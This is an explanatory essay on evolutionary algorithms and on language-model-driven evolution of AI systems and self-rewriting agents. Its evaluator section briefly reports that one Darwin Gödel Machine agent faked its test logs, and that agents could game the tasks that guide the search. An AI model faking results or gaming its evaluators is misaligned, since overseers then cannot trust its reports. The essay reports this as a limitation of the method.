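# Evolving AI systems by variation and selection: how it works, what it gains and how it goes wrong

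## How evolutionary algorithms work

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly varies candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the better-scoring ones. A candidate can be nearly anything a computer can copy and alter, such as a list of numbers that defines the shape of a wing, the weights of a neural network, a timetable or a program. Whoever runs the search has to supply a way to score candidates and a way to change them, but does not need to know what a good solution looks like. Engineers have used evolutionary algorithms since the 1960s. In the newest variety, which dates from about 2022, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes the changes.

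Evolutionary algorithms are based on an idea from biology, where adaptation by natural selection has three requirements. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some individuals must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (selection). Adaptation stops if any of these is missing. Without variation, all individuals are identical, so selection has no effect. Without inheritance, each generation is a new random draw, and useful traits are lost when the individuals that have them die. Without selection, copying errors accumulate in no particular direction.

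An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores a population of candidates, picks parents from among the better ones, copies the parents with small changes, and replaces some or all of the old population with the copies. Gains add up because each round starts from what the previous one kept.

### One generation by hand

In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1996) works through an example small enough to check on paper. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, and its score is the number of ones in it. The best string is 11111111, so the reader can follow the procedure already knowing the answer.

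The scoring rule is called the fitness function, and it determines which candidates the search keeps. When it is a program, people often call it the evaluator. In real applications, the fitness function defines the problem to be solved. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, encodes a robot's route to an exit as 200 bits, two for each of 100 moves, and scores each route by how close the robot ends up to the exit. Counting ones is a stand-in for a fitness function of this kind.

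The example starts from four random strings with an average score of 3.

| String | Bits | Score | Expected number of times chosen as a parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

To select parents, Mitchell gives each string a slice of a roulette wheel in proportion to its score and spins the wheel four times. The last column shows each string's score divided by the average score. In the example, the spins select B and D as one pair of parents and B and C as the other. A is left out by chance, as a string with a sixth of the wheel would be about half the time in four spins.

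Selection pressure is how strongly the procedure favours better-scoring candidates. With a roulette wheel, it depends on the scores themselves, not only their order. Adding 100 to every score leaves B as the best string but reduces its expected number of wins from 2 to 1.03, so all the strings have an almost equal chance of being chosen as parents.

Crossover then makes new candidates by combining parts of two or more parents. Mitchell applies it to each pair with probability 0.7, cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the tails. Cutting B and D after the first bit gives E = 10110100 and F = 01101110. By chance, the other pair, B and C, does not undergo crossover, so its offspring are exact copies.

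The algorithm then applies mutation. The mutation rate is the probability that each element of a candidate changes when the algorithm copies it, which is 0.001 per bit in this example. To illustrate, Mitchell supposes that two bits flip from 1 to 0, the sixth bit of E and the first bit of the copy of B. At that rate, two or more flips among 32 bits would occur about once in 2,000 generations. For a string of n bits, the rate can be written as c/n, where c is the average number of bits that flip.

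The four offspring now replace the four original strings.

| String | Bits | Score | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E′ | 10110000 | 3 | first bit from B, the rest from D, one flip |
| F | 01101110 | 5 | first bit from D, the rest from B |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | copy of C |
| B′ | 01101110 | 5 | copy of B, one flip |

The average number of ones has risen from 3 to 3.5, and selection produced the whole gain. The original population had 12 ones in total, while the four chosen parents (B twice, D and C) have 16. Crossover moves ones around without adding or removing any, so the total stays at 16 until the two mutations reduce it to 14.

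Over a longer run, though, selection alone would never produce a string better than B. D has a 1 in the fourth position, where B has a 0, so two well-placed crossovers between them would produce 11111110. All four original strings end in 0, so only a mutation can put a 1 there. At Mitchell's mutation rate, the first such flip takes about 250 generations on average.

The new population also lacks B, the best string in the old one. Many algorithms prevent this with elitism, which means always keeping the best candidate found so far.

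A fitness landscape is the set of all candidates with their scores, arranged so that nearby candidates differ by small changes. Mitchell traces the idea to the biologist Sewall Wright in 1931. In the landscape of the 256 possible strings, each string is next to the eight that differ from it by a single bit. When the score is the number of ones, this landscape is a single hill, since every string except 11111111 has a neighbour that scores higher. If only the score of 00000000 changed, from 0 to 9, then 11111111, with its score of 8, would be a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. All its neighbours score 7, nearly every uphill path would end there, and the best string would be eight flips away.

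### The simplest evolutionary algorithm

Theorists usually study a much barer procedure, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, whose name stands for one parent plus one offspring. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, define it like this:

1. Draw a string of n bits at random. This is the parent.
2. Copy the parent, flipping each bit with probability 1/n.
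3. Score the copy. If it scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent; otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2.

The algorithm uses no crossover and keeps only a single parent. It is elitist, because a worse copy never replaces the parent. A copy that scores the same does replace it, which lets the search move across a stretch of equal scores instead of getting stuck at the edge.

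A rate of 1/n flips one bit per copy on average, but the number varies. Lehre and Oliveto calculate that, for long strings, about 37% of copies have no flips, another 37% have exactly one, and about 18% have two. Copies with no flips are identical to the parent, so scoring them again is wasteful when scoring is slow. It usually is, which is why theorists measure running time in evaluations. Because the (1+1) algorithm can flip several bits at once, it always has some chance of leaving a local optimum, where a local search that always flips exactly one bit would stay stuck. That chance may be tiny. In the altered eight-bit example, all eight bits must flip in the same copy, which has a probability of (1/8)⁸, or about one in 16.8 million.

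On the original hill the algorithm is fast. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives the standard result that counting ones takes O(n log n) steps, meaning that the expected time grows no faster than n times its logarithm. The reasoning is short. If s ones are still missing, the probability of flipping one of those s bits and nothing else is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. The expected wait for the next improvement is then at most en/s steps. Adding up the waits from s = n down to s = 1 gives

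en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 100 bits that comes to roughly 1,400 copies, in a space of about 10³⁰ strings.

The landscape deserves most of the credit for this. Lehre and Oliveto also describe a function on which every string scores 0 except the string of all ones, which scores 1. A string with 99 ones out of 100 then looks exactly like a string with none. The scores give no direction, and the algorithm, although it is the same one, does no better than guessing. (The choice of 1/n as the rate also suits some landscapes better than others.)

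Evolution strategies, a main branch of the field, also began with one parent and one offspring. Ingo Rechenberg, and after him Hans-Paul Schwefel, developed them in Berlin in the 1960s to tune real-valued parameters, and Rechenberg applied his first version to devices such as airfoils. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel and two colleagues evolved simple automata by randomly changing their rules for moving between states, and called this evolutionary programming. John Holland at the University of Michigan was more interested in understanding adaptation in nature than in solving particular problems. His genetic algorithms, which he presented in a 1975 book, introduced large populations and crossover. John Koza later extended the approach to whole computer programs, stored as trees whose branches crossover can swap, and called this genetic programming. Mitchell reported in 1996 that the boundaries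 between these schools had partly broken down, and "evolutionary algorithm" now covers all of them.

### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Most current AI systems owe their abilities to a different way of learning from error. Gradient descent works out, for every weight in a neural network, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error:

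θ ← θ − α∇L(θ).

θ stands for the weights, L for the error and α for the size of the step. Training on one example can correct millions of weights at once. But the error has to vary smoothly with the weights, and in ordinary supervised training someone also has to supply the right answer.

Reinforcement learning does without the right answer. The system acts, a reward follows, and the method makes the actions more or less likely accordingly. A basic version is the REINFORCE rule, which *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

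θ ← θ + α Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Gₜ.

In this rule, π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the system takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and Gₜ is the total reward it collects from that step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The rule only takes the gradient of the system's own action probabilities, so the reward can come from any source, such as a game score or a passed test, but those probabilities must be differentiable with respect to the system's parameters.

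An evolutionary algorithm needs an objective that assigns every candidate a score, but the objective need not be differentiable or continuous, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021). The algorithm tries changes and keeps those that score well, without calculating a correction. It can also be applied to neural networks. For example, *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the list of a network's weights as the candidate and the network's average total reward over several episodes as the fitness.

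The (1+1) algorithm uses each evaluation only to decide whether to keep or drop the copy, so an evaluation yields at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward has the same limit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information in k such attempts at no more than k bits. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models for long reasoning tasks, points out that a single reward at the end provides a fixed amount of information however long the text is, whereas a correction on each token (a word or a piece of one) provides an amount that grows with the length.

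These figures are upper limits and give little indication of how much a system retains. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that different tokens can push the weights in nearly the same direction, so counting corrected tokens may greatly overstate the usable signal. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* adds that only a fraction of the information in a supervised example is relevant to the task.

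When reinforcement learning has an advantage over evolution, it comes mostly from how it uses the reward. It raises or lowers the probability of each action in an attempt, and it can use the timing of rewards that arrive along the way. Evolution strategies use only the total. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents this as a strength when rewards are rare or come very late, since the total is the same whenever they arrive. Skipping the gradient calculation also cuts the computation per episode by about two thirds. When a good gradient is available, though, ignoring it means running more trials.

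Gradient descent can't edit program text directly, because it relies on arbitrarily small changes and text changes by at least a whole character. Removing one bracket can stop a working program from starting. Evolutionary algorithms can still search among programs, and for decades they did so with random edits, most of which broke something. Language models trained by gradient descent can now write the edits.

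### Evolution with a language model writing the changes

In language-model evolution, a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and software runs the following cycle. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) states the cycle formally, and the other recent systems differ mainly in the details.

1. Draw a parent program from an archive of the programs evaluated so far, usually with a preference for high scores. Many systems draw a few other programs as well, to serve as inspiration.
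2. Build a prompt from the task description, the parent and its score, the other programs and an instruction about the kind of change to make.
3. Send the prompt to the model, which replies with a changed program. Often the reply consists only of passages to find and their replacements, and the software applies these to the parent to get the child.
4. Run the evaluator on the child. It returns a score and, in most systems, logs or error messages.
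5. Store the child with its score and logs, and start again at step 1 until the budget runs out.

This process still meets all three requirements. The child inherits every line that the model leaves unchanged, the model's edit provides variation, and the rule for drawing parents provides selection. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) states explicitly that a child inherits only code, and that a fragment from a good parent does not carry the parent's score with it, so each child has to be run and scored afresh. The model's weights usually stay fixed while the archive grows. Showing the model several programs and asking it to combine them serves as crossover. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes the same cycle with a pool of prompt templates, so that the wording of the request varies too.

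The candidates can be programs, as in a graph theory problem where the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) use AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, to evolve Python programs that generate graphs, instead of the more obvious method of adding and removing lines one at a time. They do this because many good mathematical objects have a short description in code, while the countless mediocre graphs on which a line-by-line search gets stuck may have none. In another mode, the candidate is a program that searches for graphs. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best graph it finds. One slow, expensive call to the model then leads to millions of trials that each need little computation.

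The time each proposal takes limits how many the search can try. The (1+1) algorithm can get through 8,000 bit strings in well under a second, but each proposal here takes at least one call to a model, and the evaluator may be even slower. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) mentions a time limit of 1,000 seconds for a single evaluation in one set of AlphaEvolve runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) counts a budget as the number of independent runs times the number of rounds in each. Its comparison allowed each method 40 runs of 200 rounds on each task, or 8,000 proposals.

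A language model takes more resources than a random operator but makes better edits. Biologists call mutation blind because it arises without regard to whether it will help. Flipping a random bit is blind in this sense, and so is the classical mutation in genetic programming, which replaces a random branch of a program with random code. A language model, unlike a random operator, has learned from a vast amount of human code what working programs look like and how people change them, and its prompt contains evidence about the parent program. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* gives the model the parent program, diagnostics from its run and the limits within which it may edit. An error message can rule out whole families of changes, so one trial may provide much more information than the single bit that the (1+1) algorithm gets from it.

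An early experiment isolates the first of these advantages. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) took a short function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They added up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables and then changing the two to a three, and tested whether a single mutation could produce a version that passed the function's tests. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, because all the repairs had to occur together by chance. With five bugs, it produced no working version in 100,000 attempts. A fairly small model trained on programmers' recorded changes to code could repair all five in one step. For such a model, the number of bugs mattered less than the number of kinds of bug, and the four misnamed variables were in effect one mistake.

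The comparison slightly understates what evolution can do, because it normally accumulates partial repairs over many generations. But partial repairs help only if they raise the score, and a function with one misnamed variable will typically fail every test, just as a function with four does. The landscape is again flat with a single peak, and an edit that makes several coordinated changes can reach the peak in one step. Lehman and colleagues could also control the size of the step in plain language. In their main experiment, they asked for a "small change" in 30% of the requests, a rough counterpart of the mutation rate.

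Informed edits also helped inside a full evolutionary loop in one small test. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) evolves formulas that fit data. Accuracy fell when random branch replacement was substituted for the model's edits, with the rest of the loop unchanged, and also when the two kinds of edit alternated. The test covered only two datasets, with five runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

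A language model used as a mutation operator can keep returning to the same few program structures. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, isolated this tendency by switching selection off. They had models mutate small programs for steering an agent around a grid, accepted every valid result, and continued each chain of mutations for 300 steps. To separate changes of structure from changes of detail, they compared the programs' skeletons, in which "turn left" and "move forward" both count as an action. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a skeleton that had already appeared. Many chains came to alternate between a few forms. Rewording the prompt or changing the model altered the speed of this convergence but did not prevent it. Random branch replacement, working in the same language under a limit on program size, showed no comparable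 convergence, so the small size of the language does not by itself explain the result.

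## The case for evolving AI systems

Researchers who favour evolving AI systems see a great advantage in the fact that the method needs only a way to score candidates, because people can often recognise a capable system without being able to write down how to build it. They also point out that search methods that improve with computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on hand-coded knowledge, and that useful inventions often rest on earlier steps that people took for other purposes.

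### The argument from Turing to open-endedness

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered how to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He didn't expect the first "child machine" to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection.

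Turing hoped that an experimenter could improve a machine faster than evolution would. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that would fix it. Language-model evolution comes close to this, since the model can read the parent's error messages before it proposes an edit. But Turing relied on a person to judge the results, whereas a modern search uses a program to score thousands of candidates.

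Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that use growing computing power have in the end beaten methods that build in human understanding, and by a wide margin. In chess, many researchers had tried to encode what strong players know, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go twenty years later, and similar ones in speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, researchers are drawn to building in knowledge because it helps at once, but its benefit levels off, while computing becomes vastly cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

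Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports evolution only indirectly. Evolution is one kind of search, but looking ahead in chess is another, and the essay's argument supports reinforcement learning at least as strongly as it supports evolution.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, applies the same trend to AI research itself in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He says most researchers follow a "manual" path, in which they look for the building blocks of intelligence one by one and will then have to fit them together, although there may be hundreds of blocks and nobody knows how they interact. Because learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones, Clune proposes automating the whole job. An AI-generating algorithm would search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and would generate the environments in which the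 systems learn. His evidence that this can work is that Darwinian evolution produced the human mind, though that doesn't show whether it can be done with a practical amount of computing. Clune accepts that the manual path might get there first and argues only that AI-generating algorithms are neglected and deserve more investment.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) and define open-endedness. Suppose a system produces a series of artifacts, and an observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict artifact number T. The series is novel if, for any fixed t, the observer's expected error keeps reaching new highs as T increases. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, seeing more of the series first reduces the expected error. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both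 novel and learnable. A stream of random digits isn't learnable, because watching it for longer never improves the predictions. An evolutionary algorithm that has reached the only peak in its fitness landscape also fails to be open-ended, because it keeps producing the same string and so its output isn't novel.

Hughes and colleagues reason that a superhuman system must by definition produce things that are new to people, and that people can benefit only if they can learn from them. A model trained on a fixed body of data eventually stops surprising an observer who has learned the same data. They therefore want to combine such models with processes that keep generating new material, such as evolutionary algorithms.

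The point about unplanned routes comes largely from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who developed it in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Engineers working on early vacuum tubes were not trying to build a computer, yet the first electronic computers depended on them. Someone who had set out to build a computer in the nineteenth century, and had kept only the inventions that looked like progress towards one, would have thrown the vacuum tube away. Supporters of open-ended search conclude that an algorithm should keep interesting candidates even when their scores are mediocre, as "stepping stones". (Stanley and Lehman's own novelty search drops the objective altogether.)

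### An evolved antenna in orbit

The classic engineering example is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes the work. Each candidate encoded the shape of a bent wire, which could branch in one version. A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate, and the fitness function combined signal strength at the required angles with the electrical match at the mission's two frequencies.

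In the team's own assessment, a pair of antennas built to its first evolved design was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional antennas designed by a contractor. NASA then changed the planned orbit, which changed the angles the antenna had to cover. The team adjusted the fitness function and evolved a replacement within about a month. The version that flew looks like a mangled paper clip, and the team doubted that an expert would have come up with it.

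The problem suited the method well because the engineers could state what they wanted in numbers and could simulate antennas accurately enough that a design that scored well on the computer also worked in the laboratory.

### Evolved algorithms at Google

The best-known results from language-model evolution come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It uses two of Google's Gemini models to write changes to code, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. FunSearch, the group's earlier system, could evolve 10 to 20 lines of a single function and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of proposals, which makes it practical to use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate.

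The headline result is in matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computation in AI. The schoolbook method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, and using his method both on the grid and to multiply the blocks, reduces the total to 49. Finding such a method amounts to splitting a particular three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, each of which corresponds to one multiplication.

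Novikov and colleagues evolved a program that searches for the pieces, rather than the pieces themselves. They started from a standard program that uses gradient descent. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of pieces it found and how often it reached that number. It also rounded every entry to a whole or half number to make sure that solutions were exact. Over 15 mutations, the program gained a different optimiser, several kinds of random noise and a penalty that pushed entries towards whole and half numbers. It eventually found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

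Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but unlike the new one, they do not work on blocks and so cannot be extended to larger matrices. For complex matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, which take six levels of blocks, the new method needs (48/49)⁶ times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer. It also works for real matrices, but the saving disappears because each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Novikov and colleagues report better methods for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, they got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

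Google also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fit 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it. The previous record was 592. External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do on mathematics in general. The constructions are public, so anyone can check them.

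Google's figures for its own computing are harder to check. The company measured all of them, on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The largest deployment is a rule that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run a waiting job. Machines often run out of memory while processors stand idle, or the reverse, and the spare capacity is then stranded. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory, the evolved rule gives the machine the priority

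−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room. Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it across the company. Measurements after deployment showed it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The team preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning solution, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers can read and debug its two lines of arithmetic.

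AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The operation became 23% faster on average and total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. According to the white paper, days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system, gives the human effort as weeks. A third change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although other design software independently found the same unnecessary bits later in the process.

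Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post about the system's first year, adds results from other fields and from customers. The evolved changes cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its large models, and FM Logistic used it to improve its routing by 10.4%. The post mostly gives single figures without describing the tests behind them, and Google also sells the product, which became generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

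Independent copies of the method provide better evidence that it works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Neither that comparison nor Google's own figures show how much evolution contributes, since a good language model might find many of the same programs through simpler search with the same amount of compute. However, Novikov and colleagues found that results on two tasks were worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time.

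### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user supplies. Clune and others have applied the same idea to the program that makes the improvements. They started from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

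The candidates are coding agents. Each is a Python program that gives a language model instructions and tools and organises its work, while the model itself stays fixed. The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and every iteration adds at most one more:

1. Draw a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
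2. Use the parent's test logs and code to decide on one new feature.
3. Have the parent build that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Keep the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The rise on the full benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours agents that scored well by luck, which probably explains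 part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues did all the scoring themselves and released the code.

The new features are the kind that a human programmer might add. The agents learned to view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model pick the best attempt. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the evolved agent also outperformed the first one when both ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

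The run also gives some support to the stepping-stone argument. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that always built on the current best would have dropped them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest working version, performance was worse on both benchmarks. It was also worse when the first agent wrote all the changes, which suggests the evolved agents had become better at editing agents.

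OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The score of 50.0% is therefore hard to interpret as a level of skill. The gain from 20.0% is more reliable because both agents used the same model, although better tools may also help a model use solutions it has memorised. Polyglot results are more reliable, since that benchmark is less widely used and, Zhang and colleagues think, less likely to be in the training data.

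The design's creators point out a limitation. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not. The agents also could not change the procedure for choosing the next feature, which the researchers had written by hand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*, work done at Meta. A hyperagent is a single program that contains the part that does the task and the part that writes the changes, and it can edit either.

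Hyperagents were tested on predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper, and on writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores and 95% confidence intervals from five runs on tasks that the search had not used.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
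| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format, so a run could make most of its gain just by fixing the format. That may be why some intervals stretch from 0.0 to above 0.5. The most informative comparison is with the version the researchers adapted to each task by hand. Hyperagents had higher medians than that version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting the system edit its own method of improvement did about as well as having experts do it, which is useful for people who want to automate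 the experts' work.

Zhang and colleagues tested the improver more directly with a transfer experiment. They took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, froze their improvers, and gave them 50 iterations to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median score rose from 0.0 to 0.630, whereas with the original improver and the same budget it stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the evolved improver produced almost the whole gain (0.620), while transferring only the evolved task-solver produced little (0.100).

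The evolved improvers had added a record of past scores and a memory for notes. In one note, the system wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced. It recommended combining them next, which is crossover with a stated reason for choosing the parents.

The head start did not clearly last. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, the tasks, the language models, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

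*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two variations on the design by other groups. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Evolving the ingredients of a language model

Self-editing agents don't change the language model inside them. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the model's architecture, its training data and the algorithm that trains it. This is close to Clune's programme, and it takes a lot of compute because scoring a candidate means training a model. The system therefore adds two parts to the usual loop: a library of human knowledge that the model consults before each proposal, and an analyser that condenses the logs of each experiment into a short report for later rounds.

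For architectures, the aim was to improve on DeltaNet, a human design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Over 1,773 rounds, the system trained small models of about 20 million parameters, then retrained the promising ones at 340 million. At that size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters, and the best averaged 52.01 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. They note that this gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times that of Mamba2, a recent human design.

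Most of the gain came from benchmarks that the search had used. The winning design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those eight benchmarks, but by only 0.25 points on the six that the researchers had held back. The improvement that carried over to the held-back benchmarks was therefore much smaller than the headline figure.

The results for data look stronger. The system evolved instructions for cleaning a large collection of text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original text and 42.42 when trained on the best rival collection. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cleaning the text raised the score by more than 18 points, from barely above guessing. The system also searched for training algorithms, and in 300 rounds it found ten that beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning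 method for language models, on a small model. On a larger model, three of the ten showed statistically significant gains across all tested subjects. Xu and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves.

ASI-Evolve only partly supports Sutton's lesson, because its search found the improvements but started from a large stock of human knowledge and kept using it. For the architecture search, its library held about 150 entries drawn from 100 research papers. Xu and colleagues found that, of the 105 successful architectures, nearly half derived from that library and 44.8% from the system's own earlier experiments, while only 6.6% were novel.

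### The need for an evaluator

Supporters of evolving AI systems concede that the method needs an evaluator that captures what people want before it can start. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve requires a program that can score every candidate. They say that a person defines the "What?" and the system works out the "How?".

Defining what the system should look for can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that would lead it to valid solutions, and many of these became apparent only after early runs had gone wrong. This weakens the argument from recognition a little. An expert may know a good answer on sight, as Turing's experimenter would, but someone has to write that judgment as code before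 the answers exist.

Where no exact measure exists, designers use a substitute. Xu and colleagues had a language model judge whether new architectures were efficient, but they acknowledge that its judgment cannot guarantee that a design will run fast on real hardware. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, self-improvement could make the omission worse with every generation. One of the system's agents also faked its test logs. In the hyperagent experiments, the researchers hid the final test tasks from the agents. They note that this prevents the agents from copying the answers, but not from gaming the tasks that guide the search.

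## The case for specifying AI systems directly

The alternative to evolving an AI system is to decide what it should do, state that precisely, and build it to match. People who favour this approach make three independent arguments against evolving systems: that it wastes effort, that it produces systems nobody has good reason to trust, and that selecting for good behaviour does not ensure that a system has the goals its makers intended.

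### The inefficiency of natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, calculated how slowly natural selection works in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). His example is a mutation whose bearers have 3% more offspring than everyone else, which is a large advantage by natural standards. If the mutation spreads at all, the number of generations it needs to reach the whole population is about

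2 ln(N)/s,

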